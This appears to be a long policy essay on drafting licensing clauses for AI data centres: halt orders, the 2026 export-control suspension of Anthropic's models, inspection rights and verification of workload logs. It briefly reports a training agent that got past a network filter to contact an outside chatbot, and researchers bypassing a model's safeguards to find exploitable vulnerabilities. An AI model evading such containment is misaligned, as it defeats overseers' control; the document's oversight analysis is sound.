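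China Telecom Americas argued in court that it should have had a live hearing. In *China Telecom (Americas) Corp. v. FCC* (2022), the D.C. Circuit held that written submissions were enough. The ruling supports the draft clause, whose first hearing must finish in seven days and would have to rely mainly on documents. It doesn't settle whether such a fast hearing would be lawful, because the company had months to prepare its case.

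Sixty days is a sensible period for phone customers to find another carrier, but it is far too long to let a dangerous training run continue, because the example site could do 2×10^26 FLOP in that time. A regulator that revokes an AI license should halt the dangerous jobs immediately and give only the remaining tenants 60 days to leave.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The first American order to take major AI models offline was based on export law. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 barring access by any foreign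 national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept running. Willison, a programmer, was sending Fable a short message every minute. He got his last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later (Willison 2026). So the company took a little over four and a half hours to cut off at least one user, and there is no sign that it had rehearsed such a request.

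That is encouraging for orders to halt a public service, which a developer can withdraw centrally. It is weaker evidence about stopping a tenant's training run, and the order didn't require Anthropic to stop any training. The order also reached well beyond the people it covered, because the company couldn't separate them from everyone else.

#### The evidence and the law

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tested several weaker models and found they could do the same.

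Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government did not publish evidence of its own that would let outsiders judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House hearing that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). If Anthropic's account is right, the order would probably have failed the draft clause's test of a substantial risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The government's account has too little information to tell whether the order would have met that test.

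The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce used a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict nearly all foreigners. It is also a stretch to call answering a person's question an export of the model, since that person never sees Fable's weights or code.

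Kessler said these letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that license applications receive. Democrats and at least one Republican at the hearing questioned the agency's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained about major policies being made through private letters to single companies.

One customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The dispute between Anthropic and the government ended before the case could have settled much. Under the draft clause, a tenant could have had a decision within seven days.

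#### How the order ended

Commerce began lifting the controls on June 26, when it let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 30 the department removed the restrictions on both models, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable the next day.

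By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. The company says the classifier works in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. This fix addresses the problem that prompted the order, but Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff for joint research and a large allocation of computing power for government testing.

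Anthropic may have offered all this willingly, since it was already working with the government on testing. It was also in a weak position to refuse. Fortune (2026) reports that it had filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion. The June 26 letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, mentions a commitment to work with the government on future releases but gives no details.

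The draft clause should limit the conditions for lifting an order to those needed to remove the danger named in the order. Otherwise, a director could halt a site over one faulty safeguard and then refuse to let it restart until the operator donated chips to the government.

### Voluntary pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work that summer. After the July breach, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Both companies continued to release models, Anthropic on September 1 and OpenAI on September 3.

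OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and announced a pause in other training, testing and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The pause, as announced, did not cover answering questions without tools. A director who wanted to keep a model available to hospitals or software companies could first order the operator to cut off only the model's tools.

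These pauses suggest that a developer can stop one kind of work and leave the rest running. They are weaker evidence of what would happen under a contested order, because each company chose what to stop and could make exceptions. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. In June it had also restricted GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports, but a company can hardly appeal against a request.

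### Political misuse

The best evidence for Thierer's worry that shutdown powers will be misused also involves Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

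These orders show how an official might use a security power against a critic, though they did not halt any computing at Anthropic. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions. Days before the first action, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security instead.

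The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a war. But Anthropic had no access to the models after the military deployed them, and the government eventually stopped defending the claim. The court thought Anthropic could have cleared this up if anyone had asked before acting.

That reasoning matters for the draft clause, which also allows orders without notice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that real urgency can justify acting without notice, as when the target of an investigation might move its money. But it held that following a statute's procedure isn't enough if the government hasn't shown a need to hurry. Only the clause's second ground now requires the director to show that a hearing would come too late. The director should have to explain the urgency in every order that takes effect immediately,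 and should give the operator a few hours to respond whenever the danger allows.

The courts have not settled how much protection companies have. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel order against Anthropic under a different procurement law. While the law in the California case refers to sabotage by an "adversary", this one covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks qualified, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic has challenged that ruling too, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

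The company's conduct was the same in both cases, so much of the difference in outcome came from the wording of the two laws. A suspension clause should avoid words such as "manipulate" or "threat to security", because an official can stretch them to cover a company that is merely uncooperative. It should also state that public criticism, or a refusal to sell to the government, can never count as evidence of danger.

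#### Internet shutdowns in India

India has ordered halts far more often than any AI regulator is likely to. Its governments can suspend internet service in an emergency or for public safety, and have done so not only during riots and protests but also to stop cheating in exams. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 116 shutdowns in India in 2023 and 84 in 2024. In Jammu and Kashmir, high-speed mobile internet was unavailable for most of the 18 months after August 2019.

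India has since adopted most of the usual safeguards. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), the Supreme Court held that governments must publish shutdown orders and that the orders must be proportionate and can't last indefinitely. Later that year the national government limited each order to 15 days. A committee must review the orders.

Oversight of past halt orders has been disappointing. Many authorities failed to publish their orders, and a parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the national government kept no central record of shutdowns. An official can follow one 15-day order with another. The review committees consist of senior civil servants who work for the governments whose orders they examine.

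An AI license would involve far fewer orders, against companies with good lawyers, so abuse would be easier to spot. It would also be more tempting, since a single order could ruin a political opponent's business. India's experience suggests making each safeguard hard to ignore:

- **Published reasons.** The regulator must publish each order within 72 hours, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. If it doesn't, the order lapses.
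- **Expiry dates.** A second order on the same facts counts toward the draft clause's 90-day limit.
- **Outside review.** Hearing officers must have fixed terms, and neither the director nor the President can dismiss them for a decision. The Supreme Court has been reducing such protections for officials, so a drafter should keep the route to an ordinary federal court as well.

Informal pressure is harder to control than a formal order. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for new models. An operator that hears a similar warning from its licensing agency may halt a job without an order, and no hearing officer would review the case. The regulator should have to log every request to stop or slow a job and publish the log each quarter.

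The American government has already taken two models offline with a private letter, under a law that Congress wrote for exports. Some people will conclude that no government should have this power, but refusing to create a licensing power would leave the government able to use export law this way. A licensing law improves matters only if officials have to use the licensing process, so the statute should bar agencies from using export or procurement law to halt computing at a licensed site on safety grounds.

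### Paying for unlawful orders

Even if a court cancels an unlawful halt order, the operator has still lost weeks of operation. In the California case, Anthropic won a declaration and an injunction, but American administrative law generally doesn't also let a company recover its losses from an agency. The law on federal liability excludes most decisions that involve an official's judgment. The licensing statute would therefore have to create a right to payment for losses from an unlawful halt.

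Compensation could be large, as RWE's claim suggests. An industry of this size could probably afford the licensees' fund if it covered only lost rent, up to a cap. Nobody could estimate the cost if the fund also had to cover a developer's lost lead over its competitors.

The adequacy of the evidence for an order should be judged by what the director knew at the time. An operator would not get anything just because the halted model later turned out to be harmless.

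Operators should also have to challenge an order promptly. E.ON, another German energy company, claimed about €380 million for reactors it closed in the 2011 shutdown. A court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016, partly because E.ON had not contested the orders when it received them. Under the draft clause, an operator that let a faulty order run for 90 days without using the seven-day hearing could claim compensation for only the first week.

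When a suspension order is retaliatory, the Treasury should compensate the victim, with no cap on lost rent. If the money came from the industry's fund, the victim and its competitors would be paying for an official's misconduct. The regulator should have to report the payment to Congress and name the official who signed the order.

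## Writing the inspection clause

A director who needs adequate evidence for a halt order will often have to send someone to the site to collect it. The inspection clause must specify who the inspectors are, how much notice they give, which rooms and records they can see, what they can copy and what happens if someone refuses them.

Vague wording on these points gives a dishonest company time. Suppose inspectors reach the example site at nine in the evening, and a guard tells them that only the manager can admit visitors and she will be back in the morning. In the twelve hours before she returns, the tenant with 60,000 chips could delete records, send a checkpoint abroad and do another 10^24 FLOP of training.

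### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC's inspection rule, 10 CFR 50.70, makes it much harder for a guard to stall inspectors. A reactor licensee must let them examine its records, premises, activities and nuclear material, according to the text on FindLaw, current to January 2025. It must also provide a rent-free private office on site, with a suggested size of 250 square feet. The NRC's resident inspectors use this office and work at the plant full time. A plant typically has two, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026).

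Inspectors have a right to "immediate unfettered access" equal to that of regular plant employees, once they show identification and comply with the plant's security and safety controls. Staff and contractors at a power reactor may not tell anyone that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) has the same wording on access, so plants have worked with it for more than a decade.

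The comparison with employees is useful because a guard can apply it at the gate without legal advice. After receiving comments on a draft of the rule, the NRC reworded it to emphasize the comparison. In 1979 an inspector questioned the procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, and the NRC took the position that inspectors must have immediate access without an escort, except in certain areas.

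An inspector with the same access as a data center operator's technicians could open any rack but couldn't read a tenant's encrypted job. The inspector would learn the chips' serial numbers but little about what they were computing. The clause must therefore also give inspectors access to the tenant's records and staff.

Resident inspectors also miss things. Peach Bottom had them in 1987, yet the NRC learned from a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. A data center inspector should be able to talk to staff in private, and the license should forbid the licensee from punishing anyone who talks to inspectors, as the NRC's rules do.

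Budget cuts at the regulator can weaken an inspection right without any change to the license. Nilsen reports that the NRC has proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40 percent, although officials said the cut would not affect resident inspectors. The licensing statute should set minimum inspection levels. Two resident inspectors at every site above 50,000 H100-equivalents and four unannounced visits a year to smaller sites seem a reasonable start. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a proposed 553-page overhaul of the NRC's reactor licensing rules, so anyone copying section 50.70 should check whether the final version changes it.

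### The Conterra letter

Telecommunications agreements rely more on paperwork than on people at the site. Conterra Ultra Broadband, an American network company, needed Federal Communications Commission approval for a deal involving foreign investors. In March 2021 it signed a letter of commitments to the Justice Department. NTIA's *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Authorization and License*, with the letter attached, asked the commission to make its approval conditional on the letter.

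Conterra agreed to permit the department's requests for site visits, approve all its requests to interview employees on site and provide all documents necessary to verify compliance. The letter covers this in one sentence, with no deadline for admitting visitors and no mention of unannounced visits. Other terms tell the department what is in the network before anyone visits:

- A security officer, whom the department can reject, must be reachable at all hours and able to meet officials in person within 72 hours.
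- Within 60 days of approval, Conterra must list its main equipment by manufacturer, model and function, along with the vendors that install and maintain it. The department may object.
- Conterra must give 30 days' notice before it introduces a new make or model of equipment, changes its ownership or services, or moves its customer records.
- It must report security incidents and material breaches of the letter within 72 hours of learning of them.

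Several of these terms would suit an AI license with little change. The notice rule for equipment is well designed because it exempts like-for-like replacements. If 5 percent of the chips at the example site fail each year, staff will replace about 14 a day, which is too many to report individually. A switch to a new generation of chips does warrant notice, because it could double the site's capacity.

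The reporting deadlines are too long. Conterra's contractors have 48 hours to tell it about a data breach, and it then has 72 hours to tell the department, so the department could wait five days to hear of one. In that time, the example site could do 1.7×10^25 FLOP of training, most of the compute used to train GPT-4. An AI license should require the tenant and the operator to report separately to the regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident.

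The letter also lets Conterra leave the security officer's post vacant for up to 60 days. An AI site needs someone on duty at all hours who can carry out a halt order, so it should always have a deputy. A similar letter from Consolidated Communications, which the government attached to NTIA's *Petition to Adopt Conditions to Licenses*, provides for an alternate officer.

If the Justice Department decides that the terms no longer deal with a security risk, Conterra must resolve the risk and give deference to the department's views on what to change. Conterra can reject a particular proposal, but if it fails to resolve the risk or breaches the terms, the department may recommend that the commission revoke its license. This is a flexible way to update technical terms, such as the format of an equipment list, but it would be a dangerous way to expand the inspectors' powers, because few companies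 would argue with an agency that could have them closed.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun to admit outsiders voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It encourages a company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

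Anthropic has so far gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

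In an early assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR on much of the report. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which may well be true.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund that work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards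 yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

OpenAI announced its AI safety program on November 16, with METR and three other organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, and none of the four organizations can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

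The rules on publishing staff interviews are also restrictive. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz is glad the program exists but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge, which seems right.

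Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three people in October, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. An outsider can't tell who is right, which is a good reason for a license to define in advance what staff may tell an inspector.

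| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspectors | Main limit on access | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC resident inspectors | NRC | Security and safety controls that also apply to employees | NRC can act against the license |
| Conterra letter | Justice Department | No timetable for site visits | Department can recommend revoking the license |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | No license at stake |
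| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Agreed topics, models and staff | No license at stake |

Anthropic compares its program to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't end their stay, and a license would give the AI regulator the same independence. Under a license, an inspector could also show confidential evidence to the director and a hearing officer, who could act on it without making it public.

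The evaluators are still worth keeping because they study how models behave, which a government inspector counting chips may not be competent to judge. The regulator could also hire them to test a halted model. But they can't replace inspectors at the example site. Its operator only rents out chips and has made no such pledge, and none of the published assessments involves checking what is physically in the racks.

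### Searches and property rights

American inspectors are also bound by the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector asked to inspect the working area of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, even though Congress had authorized such inspections.

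The warrant is fairly easy to get. A regulator doesn't need evidence of a violation if it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as a random schedule. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld a warrantless search of a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law on dismantling vehicles. Such a search is lawful only if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry and warrantless inspections are necessary to serve that interest. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will occur and limiting the time, place and scope of those inspections.

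It is uncertain whether courts would treat AI clusters as a closely regulated industry, which can be subject to warrantless inspection. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to put hotels in that category and noted that it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards). But an earlier mining case, *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), gives the regulator a good argument. The Court said that a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, should not escape warrantless inspection merely because its regulation was recent. A detailed licensing law for AI clusters would strengthen that argument. An operator that sued could still reply that data centers had run for decades without such a law.

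*Patel* matters even more for records. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotel owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck this down because the owner had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. The review it required was modest, and it suggested that an administrative law judge could hear the objection. It also accepted that officers who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

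A right to inspect a data center could also count as a taking of property, for which the government must pay. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking in a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. But the Court said that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when they are a condition of a license or permit, and gave inspections of nuclear material as one example. The condition has to relate to the risk and be roughly proportionate to it.

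A permanent office for resident inspectors is more exposed to this challenge than occasional visits, because the government would be occupying part of the building. The simplest answer is for the government to pay rent. At an assumed $50 per square foot a year, a 250-square-foot office would cost $12,500 annually, a small amount to pay to avoid a lawsuit.

### What the operator can consent to

An operator that accepts a license describing the inspections consents to them and loses much of its claim to privacy. The Supreme Court reasoned this way about a licensed gun dealer in *United States v. Biswell* (1972). Consent also helps under *Cedar Point*, since access would be a condition of running the site.

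This argument is less convincing for a site that opened before the law. Its owner could say that it already had the right to run computers in its own building, and that the government is making it give up one right to keep another. Courts would probably still allow inspections clearly tied to a serious danger. A clause that let officials search anything at any time for any reason might fail even at a new site, because the government can't attach whatever conditions it likes to a license.

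The operator can't waive other people's rights. A landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's home, and a court might treat a data center tenant's locked hall the same way. Large tenants should therefore consent to inspection themselves in the terms that the license requires them to sign. Their customers sign nothing with the regulator, so inspectors should need a warrant to read users' conversations with a model. Employees also keep the right not to incriminate themselves.

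Consent also does not necessarily let inspectors break down a door. In *Colonnade Catering v. United States* (1970), federal agents looking for untaxed liquor broke into a caterer's locked storeroom. The Supreme Court ruled against them because Congress had made refusal punishable by a fine and had not authorized forced entry without a warrant. The licensing statute should say what inspectors may do at a locked door. The safest option is to have them ask a judge for a warrant.

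### What to check at the example site

Inspectors would start by comparing the chips' serial numbers with the equipment list. They would also look for broken seals and check that each chip runs approved firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Altered firmware could make a busy chip report that it was idle.

Inspectors can't check all 100,000 chips, but they can check a random sample instead. If 1 percent of the chips are missing or altered, each random check has a 99 percent chance of landing on a sound chip, so the chance that n checks all miss the problem is about 0.99^n. For n = 300 this is 4.9 percent, so 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing or altered chip.

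The size of the site barely affects this number, which would be almost the same for a million chips. The share of bad chips matters far more. If 10 percent were bad, 29 checks would be enough, but at 0.1 percent the inspectors would need about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a bad chip. If firmware causes checks to miss bad chips half the time, the inspectors need 600 checks instead of 300.

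Whether 1 percent is a sensible target depends on what someone could do with 1,000 chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would need about 19 months to repeat GPT-4's training, so someone is unlikely to use them to train a frontier model in secret. Running a stolen model is a bigger worry. Together the chips have 80 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of 40 copies of a trillion-parameter model, although fewer could run because each copy also needs working memory.

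Inspectors need to spread their checks across 300 different servers, which they should choose themselves on the day of the inspection. H100s usually come eight to a server, but opening 38 servers should not count as 304 separate checks, because anyone cheating would probably alter whole servers. If 1 percent of servers were altered, opening 38 would find one only 32 percent of the time.

Removing the servers one at a time could be expensive, because each removal can interrupt a whole training run. If the tenant with 60,000 chips had 180 of the chosen servers, and each removal stopped its run for ten minutes, the interruptions would waste $3.6 million in rent. The inspectors should instead name all 180 at once, have staff remove them during a single pause, and watch the servers until the checks are finished. One ten-minute pause would cost about $20,000.

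Inspectors can't find unlisted chips by sampling from a list, so they also need to check random positions on the floor plan, including in rooms the operator describes as storage. They should trace network cables too, since a fast link to the building next door might mean the site is part of a larger cluster.

Power meters are a useful cross-check on the workload log. 1,000 hidden chips would be hard to detect with a meter on the whole site, because they draw only 0.7 MW out of 70 MW. But if the log shows a hall of 10,000 chips standing idle while its meter reads 7 MW, someone has to explain the difference. Inspectors can also choose a few large jobs from the log and compare them with the meter readings, the tenant's invoices and what the tenant's engineers remember.

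### Leaks and trade secrets

Operators and developers will object that inspectors could leak model weights or trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, because a trillion-parameter model's weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a rival or a foreign government would pay a great deal for them.

Inspectors can do most of this work without the weights if they know whose job ran on which chips and how much computation it used. If they have to identify a model, the tenant can compute a hash of the weights file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors can keep the hash and later check whether another file is the same model, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. Inspectors should work in pairs and use computers that stay on the site.

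Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an inspector can remember a network design. Anthropic withholds model architecture from METR partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps these evaluators' work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects. A regulator could bar inspectors from working for any AI company for, say, two years after they leave, but it would have to pay them enough to accept that.

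Federal law already gives trade secrets some protection. A federal employee who discloses them without authorization can lose the job and go to prison for up to a year, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts them from release. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for revealing data submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not for data submitted when the company knew the government might disclose them. Drafters should therefore specify in the license what the regulator may publish, and promise only as much confidentiality as the regulator can maintain.

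Honest inspectors can still lose data to hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In a much worse breach, which the US Office of Personnel Management revealed in 2015, hackers took its background-check records on more than 21 million people. A regulator that kept copies of every site's logs and network maps would be an obvious target. Most records should stay at the site, and inspectors should copy only what they need to prove a discrepancy.

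These precautions reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. The example site's operator already has to trust technicians, contractors and tenants' engineers, so a few vetted inspectors would only modestly increase the number of people who could betray that trust.

### A draft inspection clause

This clause assumes the same regulator and hearing officers as the suspension clause.

1. The director appoints the inspectors. The operator may object to a person because of a conflict of interest or a security concern, but must admit the others meanwhile.
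2. Inspectors may arrive at any hour without notice. Staff must admit them within 15 minutes of checking their identification and may not announce their presence.
3. Inspectors may enter any area containing chips, storage, network, power or cooling equipment, including areas that tenants control, and any room that could hold such equipment.
4. They may see the workload log, equipment list, network maps, meter readings and tenants' declarations. They may interview staff of the operator and large tenants in private, and no employer may punish anyone for answering.
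5. They may photograph equipment, record hashes and copy records that they need as evidence. They may not copy model weights or training code, or read users' conversations, without a warrant.
6. The regulator inspects the site at least four times a year on dates chosen at random. Any further search requires a written reason, which the operator receives on arrival.
7. A security officer or deputy is on site at all hours. The operator gives 30 days' notice of new types of chip or network equipment. The operator and large tenants each report serious incidents within 24 hours.
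8. If the operator or a tenant objects to an entry or a request for records, a hearing officer rules within 12 hours. Until then nobody may alter the equipment or records in dispute, and inspectors may stay to guard them.

The fourth and sixth paragraphs limit the scope and timing of inspections, as *Burger* requires. Random inspection dates would also support a warrant under *Barlow's* if a court decided that AI clusters were not closely regulated. Resident inspectors would still walk the halls every day, but a full search would have to follow the sixth paragraph.

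The eighth paragraph responds to *Patel* and requires a change to the suspension clause. That clause lets the director halt jobs if the operator or a large tenant willfully refuses entry to inspectors. A court could see this as punishing a company before a neutral party has heard its objection. Refusal should be a ground for suspension only if the company still refuses after a hearing officer has ruled against it or a judge has issued a warrant.

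A dangerous model could keep training during the twelve hours that inspectors may spend outside a locked hall. If the director already has adequate evidence that the training job could cause a catastrophe, it is better to halt the job under the second ground of the suspension clause, which does not require entry, and inspect the hall afterwards.

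## Specifying the workload log

An inspector must be able to check whether the workload log is true, and a director must be able to use it to identify and stop a single job. A log showing only that a tenant rented 60,000 chips in March would be no use for either. The license should therefore list what each entry contains and who supplies it.

### What each entry contains

| Field | Content | Who can supply it |
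|---|---|---|
| Job | A unique number, and the numbers of any linked jobs | Operator |
| Customer | The tenant, and the developer if different | Operator for the tenant, tenant for the developer |
| Chips | The serial number of every chip used | Operator |
| Start and end | Times, including pauses and restarts | Operator |
| Total computation | FLOP, with the number format and clock speed | Tenant; operator can calculate an upper limit |
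| Network pattern | Data sent between the job's chips and out of the building, minute by minute | Operator |
| Class of work | Whether the job changes a model's weights, which model and by what method | Tenant |
| Checkpoints | Time, size and hash of each saved copy | Operator for time and size, tenant for the hash |

The operator can fill in most of these fields without seeing the tenant's data or model. Its scheduling software already holds the job records, and its switches count the bytes passing through them without reading the contents. Its storage system records a burst of writes whenever a job saves a checkpoint, which could be about 14 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

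The tenant with 60,000 chips runs its own software, so it has to supply its scheduler's records, which the operator can compare with data from the switches and power meters.

Total computation is easy to miscalculate because the utilization figure that Nvidia chips report measures only the share of time a chip is doing anything at all. A chip can show 100 percent while doing 40 percent of the arithmetic it is capable of. The operator can calculate only an upper limit, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and peak speed. By that calculation, the whole example site would pass 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days, rather than the 29 days it takes at 40 percent of peak speed. The operator should use the 40 percent rate in the log unless the tenant or the regulator can show that another figure is right.

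### Training records

The idea of checking such records by repeating some of the work goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on large training runs without making companies disclose their models or data.

In his scheme, built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would choose chips at random, retrieve their snapshots and ask for the matching transcripts. The two sides would securely check whether retraining from the transcript would have produced the snapshot. If no transcript matched, the developer had probably used the chip for an undeclared run.

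Inspectors could check the past few months this way, and they would need to sample only a few chips to find a large run. If a hidden run had used 60,000 of the example site's chips, a random sample of five would include at least one of those chips 99 percent of the time.

Snapshots are the difficult part because they need security features that many chips already sold do not have. A license written now could still require the transcripts. With transcripts alone, inspectors can confirm that a declared run would produce the model the tenant says it produced, but not that the chips did nothing else.

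Repeating part of a run also shows how much computation it needed. Suppose the tenant claims that its chips spent a month on one model, when they spent half of that time on another. An hour of the claimed work would then take only half an hour to repeat. The repeated results will not match the originals exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, so the regulator has to allow a small tolerance.

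Repeating one hour of work on the whole site costs $200,000 in rent. If a tenant falsified half of the hourly intervals in a run, inspectors could repeat five of them for $1 million and have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one false interval. If only a tenth were false, they would need 29 repetitions for about the same chance, as with altered chips, at a cost of $5.8 million. That is about 4 percent of the $139 million rent for a 29-day run, so inspectors should probably reserve the larger sample for runs they already suspect.

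The MIRI survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that verifiers repeat work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. It calls this "a tall order" between rival countries. A domestic regulator can more easily have the tenant repeat the work in its own hall, on chips that inspectors choose and watch.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

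Scher and Thiergart also describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips do, lets verifiers check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The example site has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The log should assign each one to a job, idle time or repairs.

The table divides an imaginary day. Its last column shows how long the chips would need to repeat GPT-4's training if they were secretly training at 40 percent of peak speed.

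| Declared use | Chips | Chip-hours a day | Days to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant's training run | 60,000 | 1,440,000 | 10 (openly) |
| Chatbots and other inference | 30,000 | 720,000 | 19 |
| Small jobs | 8,000 | 192,000 | 72 |
| Idle or under repair | 2,000 | 48,000 | 289 |

A false label on the inference hall would matter much more than a false claim that 2,000 chips were broken. Inspectors can open a server and find that a chip reported as broken is in use. But an inference chip is supposed to be in use, so inspectors need some way to tell what kind of work it is doing.

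### How often reports must arrive

The whole site delivers 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day at 40 percent use. Suppose each report reaches the regulator 12 hours after the period it covers ends, and the regulator then needs a day to read it and stop a job. A run that starts at the beginning of a reporting period can continue for the whole period plus a day and a half before the regulator stops it.

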